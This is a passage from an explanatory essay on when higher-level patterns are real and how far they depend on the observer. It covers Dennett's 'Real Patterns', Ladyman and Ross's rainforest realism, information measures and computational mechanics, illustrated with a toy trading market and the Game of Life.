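# Real patterns and computational mechanics: how higher-level regularities depend on the observer

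## What is a higher-level pattern, and why does the observer matter?

A higher-level pattern is a regularity in a whole system that people can state, and use for prediction, without listing what each part does. Gases are the textbook example. The philosopher of science James Ladyman points out in *Patterns All The Way Up* that a jar of gas has on the order of 10²³ independent variables, yet the ideal gas laws describe its behaviour fairly well with only three. Whether species, markets and beliefs are also higher-level patterns is more disputed. Since about 1990, physicists and philosophers have developed several accounts of when such a description is a discovery about the system and how much it depends on the observer.

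### Ten trading programs

In a hypothetical market, ten trading programs each post one order every minute, at a whole-dollar price from $100 to $115, and a server logs every order. An analyst ignores the log and follows only the average of the ten prices.

The log is a *micro-description*, a full record of a system's parts and their states (in this toy market, the ten orders are all there is to record). The average is a *macro-variable*, a quantity computed from the parts that takes the same value for many of their states. An average of $107.50 fits roughly 30 billion sets of ten orders. The rule for computing the average from the orders, "add the prices and divide by ten", is a *coarse-graining*. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) write this as Z = f(X), where X is the state of the parts, f the coarse-graining and Z the macro-variable. Each order has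 one of sixteen possible prices, which takes 4 bits to record, so a plain log takes 40 bits a minute, while the average has 151 possible values and fits into 8 bits.

Whether the analyst loses anything by this depends on how the programs behave. Suppose each program rounds the last average to the nearest dollar, flips a coin, and quotes one dollar above or one dollar below. If the last average was $107.20, the next one will fall within 40 cents of $107 about 89% of the time. Someone with the entire log can't predict it any better, because the log has no information about future coin flips. The average then has *closure*, meaning that its future can be predicted as accurately from its own past as from the past of all the parts.

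If we change program 7 so that it quotes $115 whenever program 3 has just quoted below the average, and otherwise behaves as before, the same average can lead to different later quotes depending on which program quoted what. The analyst then lacks information that matters for predicting those quotes.

The analyst is an *observer*, meaning anyone or anything that predicts a system with given measurements, memory, computing power and tolerance for error. An observer rarely has direct access to the system. The diagram of measurement in lecture slides by Feldman (2008) places an instrument between nature and the observer. The instrument reduces the system's states to fewer dimensions and sorts them into discrete symbols, so some coarse-graining usually happens before the observer starts looking for patterns.

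### Measuring information

The mathematics in these accounts comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, and from the theory of computation. It relies mainly on five ideas.

*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about a variable's value, H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible values and p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47. In the coin-flipping market, the next row of the log has 10 bits of entropy, given the last average, and the next average has only about 2.7, so how random the market looks in the same minute depends on which variable someone is trying to predict.

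*Mutual information* is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y. If one program buys or sells on a fair coin flip and another copies it nine times in ten, the mutual information between their choices is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

Both quantities need probabilities, but *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(x), is defined for a single string of symbols x, as the length of the shortest program that outputs x. For example, "01" repeated a million times is two million bits long, but a program that outputs it needs only about 20 bits for the count, plus a fixed overhead for the block and the instruction to repeat it. A record of two million coin flips would almost certainly need a program of about two million bits. In *Between order and chaos*, the physicist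 James Crutchfield (2011) raises two difficulties with using K to describe physical systems. No algorithm can compute K for every string, and K is largest for pure noise, so it measures randomness rather than structure.

*Conditional Kolmogorov complexity*, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. Let x be a record of 1,000 coin flips and y the same record with heads and tails swapped. K(x) is then about 1,000 bits, but K(x|y) is only the few bits needed for a program that swaps them back.

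A process has the *Markov property* when, given its present state, its earlier history doesn't help predict its future. A price that repeats its last move with probability 0.7, whatever came before, has the property if its state is defined as the last move. A price that always rises after two successive falls, and otherwise moves at random, lacks the property under that definition but has it if the state is the last two moves. Whether a process has the Markov property therefore depends on how its state is defined, and much of computational mechanics concerns finding the definition that gives it the property.

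### The problems behind the three accounts

Computational mechanics came out of the study of turbulence. Physicists in the late 1970s had long series of fluid velocities measured at a single point, and they suspected that the cause was chaos, in which fixed equations amplify tiny differences until the behaviour looks random. Crutchfield (2017) writes in *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* that by 1987 they could estimate such equations from the data, but only if they happened to choose a mathematical form that suited the system. If they chose the wrong form, the estimate failed and they couldn't tell where to look for a better one. In 1989, Crutchfield and Karl Young proposed extracting the representation from the behaviour itself, by grouping all the histories that lead to the same predictions into a single *causal state*.

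Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, asked a different question, which was whether beliefs really exist or neuroscience will show that they are a fiction. Most philosophers thought that one had to choose, but Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, looked for a position in between. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract points that physics uses because they are useful. Many abstract points are not useful, such as his example of "Dennett's lost sock center", the middle of the smallest sphere around every sock he had ever lost. Talk of beliefs is useful because it lets people constantly predict one another, and Dennett thought that this success depends on a pattern in behaviour. He called a pattern real if some description of the data is more efficient than an item-by-item record.

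In their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*, James Ladyman and Don Ross extended the idea from minds to science as a whole. They asked how the special sciences, roughly everything other than fundamental physics, relate to physics. W. V. Quine's older answer admitted only physical objects and sets of them, a view he compared to a desert landscape. Ladyman and Ross called their alternative *rainforest realism* because it includes whatever real patterns the sciences find at their various scales. They did not expect physics to explain all of these patterns. In their reply to critics in the symposium *Protecting rainforest realism* (Stanford, Humphreys et al., 2010), they wrote that they expected no fundamental physics of chairs, though metaphysics should still help to explain why some observers find it useful to pick chairs out of the underlying structure.

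The argument continues, and Tyler Millhouse, co-editor of a 2026 volume of essays on Dennett's idea, explained why it matters in the University of Arizona College of Information Science's interview *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026). Many people conclude that all scientific models are to some extent useful fictions because they are simplified and idealised. Millhouse thinks information theory can show in what sense an imperfect model is still about reality.

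### Choosing the question or making up the answer

All three accounts give the observer a role, which tends to make readers doubt that patterns are facts about the world. "Depends on the observer" can mean two things, and only one of them supports that doubt.

Patterns depend on the observer in the harmless sense that the observer chooses the question. A second analyst in the coin-flipping market might ignore the average and follow the gap between the highest and lowest quotes, which is exactly $2 in 99.8% of minutes. The two analysts track different things, and neither gives the other a reason to stop. Dennett borrows a similar case from the philosopher William Wimsatt, in which an insect-eating bird tracks single insects while an anteater averages over an area full of ants.

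Observers also choose how much error to tolerate. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in the same series of data. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many misses. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he misses only about 5% of the time, but each prediction takes him much more work. Both beat chance, and Jones may even end up richer, because his quicker method leaves time for more bets. Dennett sees no need to call either pattern the true one. But neither gambler decides whether a bet wins. Ladyman makes the same point with James Clerk Maxwell's definition of a particle as a body so small that, for the purpose at hand, the distances between its parts do not matter. A planet can be a particle under that definition. The physicist chooses the purpose, but whether treating a body as a particle works for that purpose "comes from the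 world".

The damaging claim is that the observer makes up the answer. A trader might be convinced that the average rises in the seventh minute of every hour. Nothing in the programs' rule refers to the clock, so the pattern exists only in the trader's head, and over the long run the bet wins no more often than it would at any other minute. Dennett's own example is astrology, whose followers think they see an elaborate system of patterns in events. He remarks that people have got rich by selling those patterns, but nobody has by betting on them. He sets this against the view he attributes to Richard Rorty, that the patterns people find in one another's behaviour exist only in the eyes of the beholders.

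Betting separates these cases neatly, but it will not separate every case. Dennett accepts that two ways of attributing beliefs to a person could both predict reliably over the long run and still disagree about crucial cases, with no deeper fact to settle which is right. McAllister, a philosopher of science, argued that a similar, earlier proposal by James Bogen and James Woodward gives no coherent way to tell which patterns in data are evidence of a real phenomenon.

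### Why a complete log need not give a prediction

Suppose ten AI agents replace the ten trading programs, each placing orders and sending messages on somebody's behalf, and the operator records every action. Even a patient observer with the full record may be unable to predict how the group will behave.

Rows of the log hardly ever repeat, so an observer can rarely use what followed a row in the past to predict what will follow it now. Ten agents that make free use of sixteen prices have about 1.1 trillion possible joint actions a minute, and a year has only 525,600 minutes, so probably no row occurs twice in a year. The average has only 151 possible values, which recur constantly, so an observer can learn about it from experience. A log of actions may also leave out what drives the next action, such as an agent's stored memory or the instructions it has just received. If it does, it is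 not a complete micro-description, however long it gets.

Even when an observer knows the state of every part and the exact rule by which the parts change, using the rule can take too much computation to be practical. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one fixed rule. In principle, one could build a computer in this grid that plays chess against itself. Predicting its next move cell by cell means computing a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who has guessed that it is playing chess can look for a good move instead, and will usually predict the next move in a moment, at some risk of error. Crutchfield says that a list of the positions and momenta of all the molecules in the gas is so large that it is useless as a description.

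The observer therefore needs a coarse-graining, which the log does not contain. Even if each of the ten agents can only buy or sell, they have 1,024 joint actions, and there are about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ ways to sort those into two classes, which is too many to try. Rosas and colleagues use deep learning as a cautionary example, because engineers can have a full description of a network's components and their interactions and still be unable to tell from it where any higher-level organisation lies.

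The obvious coarse-graining may also be the wrong one. In the market where program 7 watches program 3, the average alone gives worse forecasts than the log. Adding one bit that records whether program 3 has just quoted below the average makes the forecasts as good as any based on the log, and requires only 9 bits a minute instead of 40. An observer could work out that bit from any row of the log, but would first have to discover that program 3 is the one to watch.

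## What makes a pattern real, according to Dennett?

Dennett aims to show that beliefs might well be real patterns, not to prove that they are. He does this by finding simpler cases in which the parallel claim is plainly right. He starts with printed dots, then moves to the Game of Life and finally to people. Prediction matters in all three because he thinks people can interpret one another only if they can predict one another, even if they seldom make the predictions explicitly.

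### Six frames of dots

One program printed all six frames, labelled A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which makes five black squares. Dennett calls this pattern *bar code*. The program also added noise by turning some black dots white and some white dots black. The reprint of the paper in Bedau and Humphreys's *Emergence* (2008) gives the noise rates as 25% for frames A and C, 10% for B, 1% for D, 33% for E and 50% for F. At 50% the squares disappear, because every dot is as likely to be black as white, whatever its original colour.

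Suppose someone has to send one of these frames to a person who can't see it. The sender can transmit any frame as a *bit map*, an item-by-item record that takes 900 bits. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin called a series random if no description much shorter than the series can reproduce it. Dennett reverses this definition and says that a series has a pattern if some description of it is more efficient than the bit map. For frame D, the sender can describe the bar code pattern and then list the roughly nine exceptions.

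The number of bits needed to describe the exceptions depends on the noise rate, p. In the best possible code, an exception takes log₂(1/p) bits and a dot that fits the pattern takes log₂(1/(1 − p)). The average per dot is the binary entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), so the whole frame takes 900 × H(p) bits. At 1% noise, each of the nine exceptions takes about 6.6 bits and each of the other 891 dots about 0.0145 bits, for a total of about 73 bits.

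| Frame | Noise | Expected exceptions | Bits for the exceptions | Saving over the bit map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 823 | 77 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

The sender also has to describe bar code itself, which takes the same number of bits for every frame. Describing frame E this way therefore saves bits only if the sender and receiver share a language that can express bar code in fewer than 77 bits. For F, the description is slightly longer than the bit map.

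The saving also depends on a good code. Dennett's sample description of frame D lists the numbers of the dots that break the pattern. Identifying one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so such a list would need about 90 bits for D but about 2,250 for A, two and a half times the length of the bit map. Frame A still has a real pattern, because a description shorter than the bit map exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". This test is generous, and Ladyman and Ross later added conditions to it.

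Dennett says a description must belong to a system that can describe every possible frame. This stops the sender from cheating by naming the frames A to F in advance and then sending a single letter. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so the longest names would need 900 bits, the same as the bit map.

People do not always want an exact copy, however. Someone who cares only that frame A is bar code with 25% noise will see the same pattern in A and C. Someone else might ignore the noise, or want to remove it, as a copy editor removes misprints. Both can leave out the 730 bits of exceptions. *Brainchildren*, the Bactra Review's note on Dennett's essays, points out that randomness compresses very well when the aim is to reproduce a signal's statistics instead of one instance of the signal, since anyone can model coin tossing by tossing a coin. By that standard even frame F has a short description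 ("colour 900 dots by coin toss"). Computational mechanics works with statistics in this way, whereas Dennett's criterion applies to a single set of data.

### Patterns that nobody can find

Dennett also says that a pattern is "by definition" a candidate for recognition, and that there is something self-contradictory about an indiscernible one. This is hard to reconcile with a criterion that doesn't require anyone to be able to find the description. The philosopher John Haugeland accused him of switching between two definitions, one that makes patterns depend on whoever recognises them and one meant to be independent of any particular recogniser.

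Frame B in Dennett's "Real Patterns" is a grid of 900 black or white dots that shows a row of bars with 10% noise. The bars are obvious to anyone who looks. But if someone cuts the same 900 bits into groups of four and prints each group as a hexadecimal digit, hardly anyone could tell the result from a random series. Dennett says that in such cases the pattern is there all along, and that creatures with other senses or interests might notice it. Knowledge makes a similar difference among people. Expert chess players can accurately recall a position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse when the pieces are placed at random. Novices find both boards equally hard.

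The noise in frame F is only pseudo-random, which means that a short program produced it. Dennett remarks in a footnote that anyone with a description of his computer's generator could reproduce its digits exactly. A program containing the generator, its starting value and the instruction for bar code would print frame F, and would probably be shorter than 900 bits. So F probably has a real pattern by the compression criterion, although nobody could find it by looking at the dots.

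Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, replied to Haugeland that the two definitions coincide, because any sequence that is not mathematically random has a pattern that some possible observer could recognise. The possible observers range up to the whole universe. By recognition he meant only telling things apart and reacting differently to them, and he admitted that a more technical word would have been clearer. An observer can recognise a pattern without knowing what it is made of. For example, people often recognise the word "boat" from too far away to make out the "b" by itself.

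The theory of computation supports this reply. An observer with unlimited time could run all programs shorter than the data in parallel and wait for one to print the data. A 900-dot frame has nearly 10²⁷¹ such programs, and the observer could never rule out a pattern while the search was still running. But if there is a pattern, the search will eventually succeed, so every real pattern is recognisable in principle. Requiring that some possible observer could recognise a pattern therefore excludes nothing that passes the compression test. This makes patterns objective, as Dennett wants, but the observer no longer helps to decide which ones are real.

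The observer still matters for which patterns are worth using. In *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, Gładziejewski (2025) treats this question as separate from whether a pattern is real. Minds cannot compute Kolmogorov complexity (K), so Gładziejewski suggests that they work with a more practical quantity, the number of bits needed to state a model plus the number needed to correct its errors.

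His example is the string 0110111001101110, with a simplified count of one bit per error. "Repeat 01 eight times" takes 2 bits for the model and 10 for the errors, or 12 in total. "Repeat 01101111 twice" takes 8 bits for the model and 2 for the errors, or 10 in total. Copying out the string takes 16 bits, so the second model gives the shortest of the three descriptions. But "repeat 01101110 twice", which isn't among the candidates, reproduces the string without errors and takes only 8 bits. Even for sixteen digits, the shortest description considered may not be the shortest one that exists.

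### The Game of Life and the three stances

The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, adds change over time. Each cell on the grid has eight neighbours. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and any other cell is off. There are no other rules and no hidden state, so anyone who knows the state of every cell can work out the next state without error.

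Some arrangements behave like objects. Four cells in a square never change. Three cells in a line alternate between a row and a column. A *glider*, made of five cells, cycles through its shapes in four ticks and ends up one cell further along a diagonal. An *eater* can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. Dennett points out that gliders travel and can die, even though nothing moves at the level of cells, where each cell has a fixed place. Predictions about gliders and eaters also need the qualifier "usually", since stray debris can break them.

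Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting such a world. An observer who takes the *physical stance* predicts from what a thing is made of and the laws that govern it. One who takes the *design stance* assumes that it will do what it is built to do. One who takes the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent and asks what it ought to do, given its beliefs and goals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* illustrates the physical stance with a pot on a burner, the design stance with an alarm clock, and the intentional stance with a human or an advanced chess computer.

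The chess computer described earlier allows all three. Its builders could in principle use gliders and eaters as the parts of a universal computer, which can run any program. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the game, calculated that a self-reproducing machine with such a computer inside it would need about 10¹³ cells. With cells a millimetre across, the screen would have to be three kilometres wide.

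By Dennett's rough figures, predicting this machine's next chess move from the physical stance takes on the order of 10¹⁸ cell updates. A computer making a trillion updates a second would need about twelve days. The prediction would be certain if the observer had recorded every cell, including the debris.

An observer who takes the design stance reads certain streams of gliders as symbols and follows the machine's program, without computing the individual cells. The resulting predictions can fail if debris hits the machine. An observer who takes the intentional stance doesn't need to follow the program either. Knowing the position on the board, the rules of chess and which glider streams stand for which moves, the observer can predict that the machine will make the best move available. This prediction can also fail if debris hits the machine, or if the program plays badly. Elsewhere in the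 paper, Dennett says that the intentional stance can usually rule out only about 90% of a chess player's legal moves. If the moves were otherwise equally likely, this would provide log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information per move.

When predictions from different stances conflict, the physical stance overrides the design stance, which overrides the intentional stance. But Dennett thinks observers usually lack the resources for the computation a more detailed stance requires, and that such a stance is harder to transfer from one system to another. He made a related point about ordinary chess computers in *Intentional Systems* (1971). People mostly keep the physical stance for breakdowns, when one simple fact, such as that the machine isn't plugged in, is enough to explain the problem.

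The chess example differs from the frames because its high-level description doesn't preserve the underlying detail. Someone who has "bar code" and the list of exceptions can restore frame A dot by dot, but nobody can restore trillions of cells from "White will take the queen". Gliders shorten the calculation, but they do little to shorten an exact record of a Life world, because the starting grid and the one rule already reproduce its whole history. *Real Patterns* treats both shorter records and shorter calculations as compression. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) also criticises the idea that high-level models are compressed versions of a system's fine-grained behaviour, arguing that data science practice undermines this traditional justification for real patterns. The chess example is therefore better evidence for patterns that reduce the computation needed for prediction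 than for patterns that shorten records.

Dennett's argument that beliefs are real depends on the fact that attributing them makes behavior easier to predict. If someone throws a brick at a person, anybody can predict that the person will duck. It would be hopeless to derive the same prediction by following photons to the eye and neurotransmitters through the nerves.

### Jones, Brown and Ella

The frames can be used to calculate how much the two gamblers, Jones and Brown, would win. Dennett supposes that Jones bets on plain bar code in data like frame E. On even-money bets of a dollar, Jones would gain an average of 34 cents per bet, and Brown, who is wrong 5% of the time, would gain 90 cents. If Jones can place three bets in the time Brown takes to work out one, Jones makes slightly more money.

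Brown's description is probably shorter than Jones's. The exceptions to his pattern would take about 258 bits a frame, against Jones's 823, so Jones's description could be shorter only if Brown's extra rule takes more than 565 bits to state. But Dennett's criterion only requires a pattern's description to be shorter than the bit map, not the shortest available.

Observers rarely make this trade-off deliberately. Dennett thinks biological evolution has mostly made it for them in the design of their sense organs, and cultural evolution has mostly made it in their everyday picture of the world. Scientists also accept errors for simplicity. Engineers use Newton's mechanics where Einstein's would be more accurate, and economists assume that traders are perfectly rational and perfectly informed.

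Dennett then has the two gamblers, Brown and Jones, interpret a woman called Ella. They broadly agree about what she believes and wants, but each idealises her a little differently, so they sometimes bet differently on what she will do. In the most serious case, Brown correctly predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones disagrees. In other cases Brown is wrong, for example about whether she will order the steak or the lobster. Both men treat their own failures as noise. There may be no pattern in which of them wins, in which case neither can use the results to improve his theory.

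Dennett rejects the seemingly natural conclusion that, if Ella does kill herself, Brown understood her and Jones did not. Jones allowed for some errors from the start, and he is no more unprincipled here than Brown was about the lobster. Details of Ella's last moments, or perhaps much earlier ones, would certainly have favoured Brown's prediction. But both men had chosen to ignore such details so that they could predict with little effort, and anyone who brings them in has moved down to the design or physical stance. Still, a theory about Ella is wrong if it can only be saved by claiming that she mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil.

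Dennett accepts that over enough bets either Brown or Jones will often pull ahead, but he denies that one of them must. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him in 2018 still saying that there can be "a tie for first" between two interpretations, with no other evidence to break it. His position doesn't really require an exact tie, because the score depends on how much each mistake matters. Anyone responsible for Ella's safety would care far more about Brown's one success than about any number of dinners, and would have good reason to use his interpretation. That makes it the better tool for the purpose, but a deeper fact would be needed to support the further claim that only Brown's interpretation describes what Ella really believed.

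The example can't settle whether there is such a fact. If beliefs were sentences written in Ella's brain, somebody could in principle read them and tell which account of her beliefs was right. Dennett makes his conclusion conditional on there being no explanation of that kind.

### Five positions on belief

Jerry Fodor thought there was such an explanation. On his view, beliefs are structures in the brain, written in a "language of thought", and behaviour looks untidy because errors and other interference obscure a clean process underneath. The six frames came about in the same way, as anyone could see by reading the program. Dennett calls Fodor's position industrial-strength Realism.

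Dennett answers with a second set of frames. The program scattered black dots around five vertical lines, densely near each line and more thinly further away, so there were no edges. It then repeatedly picked a strip three dots high at random and gave all three dots the colour of the majority. Edges appeared, much like those of bar code, although the program had no instruction to draw them. A careful observer can still tell the two processes apart, because the new edges are often a dot or so out of place, but may reasonably describe both results as bar code. Dennett thinks that the sharp edges of beliefs could have a similar origin. Words are discrete, so putting a complicated state of mind into a sentence makes it look more definite than it is. Selection can also produce orderly behaviour without any rule written in the head. The second set of frames shows only that a clear pattern doesn't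 require a clear original, so Fodor could still be right about brains.

Some readers of a draft took this to mean that beliefs don't cause anything. Dennett replied with the example of a restaurant window sign that says "Free Lunch". The sign would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning would affect the crowd more than changing the colour of its letters. Experimenters could test both claims by varying the sign. Dennett thinks that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has already found a causal power.

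Donald Davidson's view was closer to Dennett's. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne attributes to both philosophers something like the view that there is no gap between our best judgements about what a person believes and the truth about it. They disagreed about what follows when two good interpretations differ. Davidson compared such interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks the comparison fails because switching scales doesn't require anyone to change a bet about the weather, whereas switching interpretations can change one's bets about a person. The example supports him on this point, since Brown and Jones make different bets about Ella.

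Dennett presents Richard Rorty as less of a realist about beliefs than himself. He suggests Rorty might say that talk of beliefs seems to succeed only because its users encourage one another to think so. Dennett replies that a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart represents the coast accurately. He later agreed, in *Back from the Drawing Board*, that he had been unfair to Rorty in labelling his view "irrealism". He also called it at least a tactical mistake to have described his own view as "mild realism".

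Paul Churchland accepted that talk of beliefs predicts behaviour very well, but he expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people would stop talking about beliefs, except perhaps in everyday life. Dennett called this a hunch, though he allowed that it could happen. A detailed enough account of the brain would certainly predict some of what now counts as noise. But the more noise it predicted, the closer it would come to a bit map of the neurons, and the harder it would be to use.

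## What do Ladyman and Ross add to Dennett's account?

Dennett's compression test accepts some patterns that hardly anyone would call discoveries. In a million records of twenty fair coin flips each, about two should alternate perfectly between heads and tails. In a suitable code, "HT ten times" is shorter than such a record, but it doesn't help predict the twenty-first flip. The test also accepts good patterns padded with irrelevant detail, as long as the description is still shorter than the bit map.

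Dennett clearly wanted patterns to support predictions, since he had his gamblers bet on them. Ladyman and Ross wrote this requirement into the definition and added a rule against redundancy. *Is any pattern nonreal?* (McAllister 2026) describes their changes as an attempt to close loopholes in Dennett's criteria, but argues that the improved criteria fail too.

### The definition

In *Every Thing Must Go*, Ladyman and Ross define a real pattern by two conditions, paraphrased here. First, the pattern must be projectible. Second, it must have a model that carries information about some data in an encoding with less *logical depth* than the bit map, and a physically possible device must not be able to work out the same data from a simpler real pattern. Suñé and Martínez analyze this definition term by term in *Real patterns and indispensability*.

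Ladyman and Ross say that x projects y when we can calculate y from x. An astronomer who knows the current positions and velocities of several bodies can use the equations of gravity to calculate where one of them will be next year. The equations are projectible because they also work for many starting positions that nobody has observed. A program with the single rule "given this x, output this y" does not qualify. Suñé and Martínez object that requiring a program to cover many cases won't exclude this kind of rule, because a programmer can join a thousand inputs into one long x and their outputs into one long y. They therefore require the program that calculates y from x to be very short. This excludes a table of answers, which grows with every case it covers, but not the equations, which stay the same length.

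On their reading, x must determine y completely, so that K(y|x) is close to zero. Few scientific patterns would meet this condition if y had to be an exact outcome. In the coin-flipping market, the average determines the probabilities of the next average but not its value. In his chapter for the 2026 volume, Ladyman accepts that scientific patterns are lossy, meaning that we can use them to recover what the underlying system does only approximately or probabilistically. Boyle's law, for example, fits real gases only roughly, and only when their volume changes slowly. The sensible way to apply the condition to such patterns is to let y be a probability or a range.

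In its simplest form, Charles Bennett's logical depth is the number of steps that a string's shortest program takes to run. His full definition, as Wikipedia's *Logical depth* explains, also allows slightly longer programs. Otherwise, a program one bit shorter than the others would determine the string's depth even if it took a billion years longer to run.

A record of coin flips has high Kolmogorov complexity but little depth, because its shortest program just prints it. An endlessly repeated "01" has little of either. A deep string has a short program that takes very long to run. The state of a large Game of Life grid after a billion ticks might be an example, if nothing reaches it faster than computing every tick.

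Depth and length give the same verdicts on Dennett's frames of dots. The best encoding of a frame has no regularities left, so a program can print the encoding in about as many steps as it has bits. Printing the best encoding of frame D takes about 73 steps, while printing the bit map takes at least 900. Suñé and Martínez consider depth an unusual choice and use Kolmogorov complexity instead, though they note that John Collier, who co-wrote the chapter with Ladyman and Ross, had given reasons for using depth to discuss physical complexity. Depth is arguably more relevant than length to Dennett's chess computer example, since treating the computer as a chess player mainly saves calculation.

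Ladyman and Ross's rule against redundancy is meant to keep all and only the patterns needed to reconstruct the data completely. Suppose an analyst tracks the market average and the phase of the moon. If the moon makes no difference to the programs, the average alone is just as useful, so the rule removes the longer description that includes the moon. The rule doesn't replace the average with the full log, because the log is more complex.

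### A perspective that nobody need occupy

Ladyman and Ross's definition refers to a physically possible device, not a person. Ladyman explains that anyone who uses a theory is part of the universe, and so cannot have a complete description of it that includes themselves. They also need channels for receiving information and internal states to compute with. Dennett had counted the whole universe among his possible observers, which Ladyman's argument rules out.

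A regularity in the weather of a planet that nobody will ever visit is still real if a physically possible instrument could record it and use it to make predictions. What is real then depends on what physics allows an observer to do, however limited actual observers are.

In the 2010 symposium by Stanford and colleagues, Ladyman and Ross gave a reason for stopping at that limit. They wrote that if no information about some structure could ever reach observers elsewhere, the structure would be "a perfectly idle conjecture". They called this attitude a sensible stance and did not claim to have proved that unreachable patterns don't exist.

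A record of every atom in a fluid would not make the fluid redundant under Ladyman and Ross's definition, even if physics allowed somebody to store it, because the record would be far more complex than a description of the fluid's density, pressure and temperature. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, describes a sealed box of fluid a few centimetres across. It contains about 10²⁴ atoms, so a full description of their positions and velocities takes 6 × 10²⁴ numbers. At 64 bits each, these numbers would fill nearly 50 trillion one-terabyte disks.

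### A rainforest instead of a desert

Ladyman and Ross also used the definition to say what exists. Quine had said that "to be is to be a value of a variable", meaning that we should write out the best overall scientific theory in formal logic and accept whatever objects it has to refer to. Ladyman and Ross's slogan, "to be is to be a real pattern", is a nod to Quine, as Schubert (2013) points out. Ross had already coined a name for this view in *Rainforest Realism* (2000).

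Ladyman thinks Quine's method counts very few things as real. Fundamental physics is incomplete, so it cannot yet provide a list of what exists. Most of physics deals with things that are not fundamental, and the method would exclude these along with species and beliefs. Joining all the sciences into one theory would not solve the problem. One branch of physics treats an iron bar as continuous matter and another treats it as a lattice of separate atoms, so a theory that asserted both would contradict itself.

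Ladyman and Ross avoid the contradiction by saying that things exist relative to a scale, which can be one of length, time, energy, or the number of parts and interactions. A few particles in a vast volume do not make up a gas, although the particles exist. But the best laboratory vacuum is denser than the gases astrophysicists study, so whether a region contains a gas depends on the scale at which someone studies it. Even the chemical elements exist only at certain energy scales, since electrons separate from nuclei at high enough temperatures.

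Under rainforest realism, many kinds of things are real. Ladyman (2008), in *Structural Realism and the Relationship between the Special Sciences and Physics*, says that people who take science seriously should accept things such as markets, phonemes, episodic memories and mating displays, because sciences that refer to them have explained and predicted successfully. He and Ross impose one restriction. If a hypothesis in a special science conflicts with fundamental physics, scientists should reject it for that reason alone, but they should not reject a hypothesis in fundamental physics just because it conflicts with a special science.

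The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected to this privilege in the symposium. By "fundamental" physics, Ladyman and Ross mean the part of physics that measurements anywhere in the universe carry information about. Humphreys argued that the physics that has helped biology or chemistry has nearly always come from other parts of the field. He added that doctors' knowledge that doxycycline treats Rocky Mountain spotted fever is far more secure than anyone's knowledge of quantum gravity.

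Ladyman and Ross replied that they were relying on the aim of unifying the sciences, not on physics' record of success. They argued that only a theory tested by every measurement could help unify all the sciences. They had also required any serious metaphysical claim to help unify at least two scientific hypotheses, one of them from fundamental physics. In his 2026 chapter, Ladyman calls that requirement problematic and suggests replacing fundamental physics with "a more fundamental theory", which concedes part of Humphreys's point.

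Katherine Hawley, a metaphysician, asked the more basic question of whether individual things are real patterns at all. She found passages in the book that describe individuals as second-order real patterns, and others that describe them as bookkeeping devices for tracking real patterns. A chair or a company exists on the first reading, but on the second it is a convenient label for something that exists. In their reply, Ladyman and Ross admitted that their account of structure was incomplete, but they didn't settle which reading they meant.

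Scale-relativity can also lead people to treat scales as more independent than they are. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a *superposition*, a combination of states that correspond to different measurement results. If the measuring device also obeys quantum mechanics, its pointer should end up in a superposition, but physicists always see a single reading. Ladyman and Ross tried to dismiss this problem, partly by arguing that the device is a pattern at a larger scale and need not have a quantum state.

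Egg (2018), in *Dissolving the Measurement Problem Is Not an Option for the Realist*, replies that the purpose of a measuring device is to let something microscopic affect something large. The pointer's position therefore lacks closure, since someone who knows the particle's state can often predict the reading better than someone who knows only the pointer's past positions. Egg seems right. Different scales can have different objects without being independent of one another.

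### A noisy string that passes the test

Suñé and Martínez found that the rule against redundancy doesn't work. They first restate the definition in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. A pattern P is real if there is some dataset D such that P carries some information about D and there is no string Q with K(D|Q) = 0 and K(Q) < K(P). The second condition means that no string simpler than P is enough by itself to reproduce all of D.

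P needs to carry only *some* information because scientists seldom find a pattern that describes an entire dataset. Geneticists study CpG islands, stretches of DNA where the base C is unusually often followed by G, even though a map of the islands is not enough to reconstruct a genome. Mathematical methods that split a string into its regularities and its noise extract all the regularities at once and may discard features that matter to biologists, so Suñé and Martínez do not simply adopt them. For example, in the worm *C. elegans*, clusters of the bases A and T recur about every ten bases in regions that make up roughly a tenth of the genome. The exact spacing may be partly an accident of evolution, but it is still part of the pattern that biologists study.

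The counterexample begins with three random strings, A1, A2 and A3, of 200 MB each. Joined, they form A (600 MB), and two copies of A form the dataset D (1,200 MB). Since A is random, no program much shorter than 600 MB can output D. Someone who already has A needs only the instruction to print it twice, which takes about 54 bytes. Someone who has only A1 must also store A2 and A3, which take up 400 MB. Both A and A1 count as real patterns under the definition, as they should.

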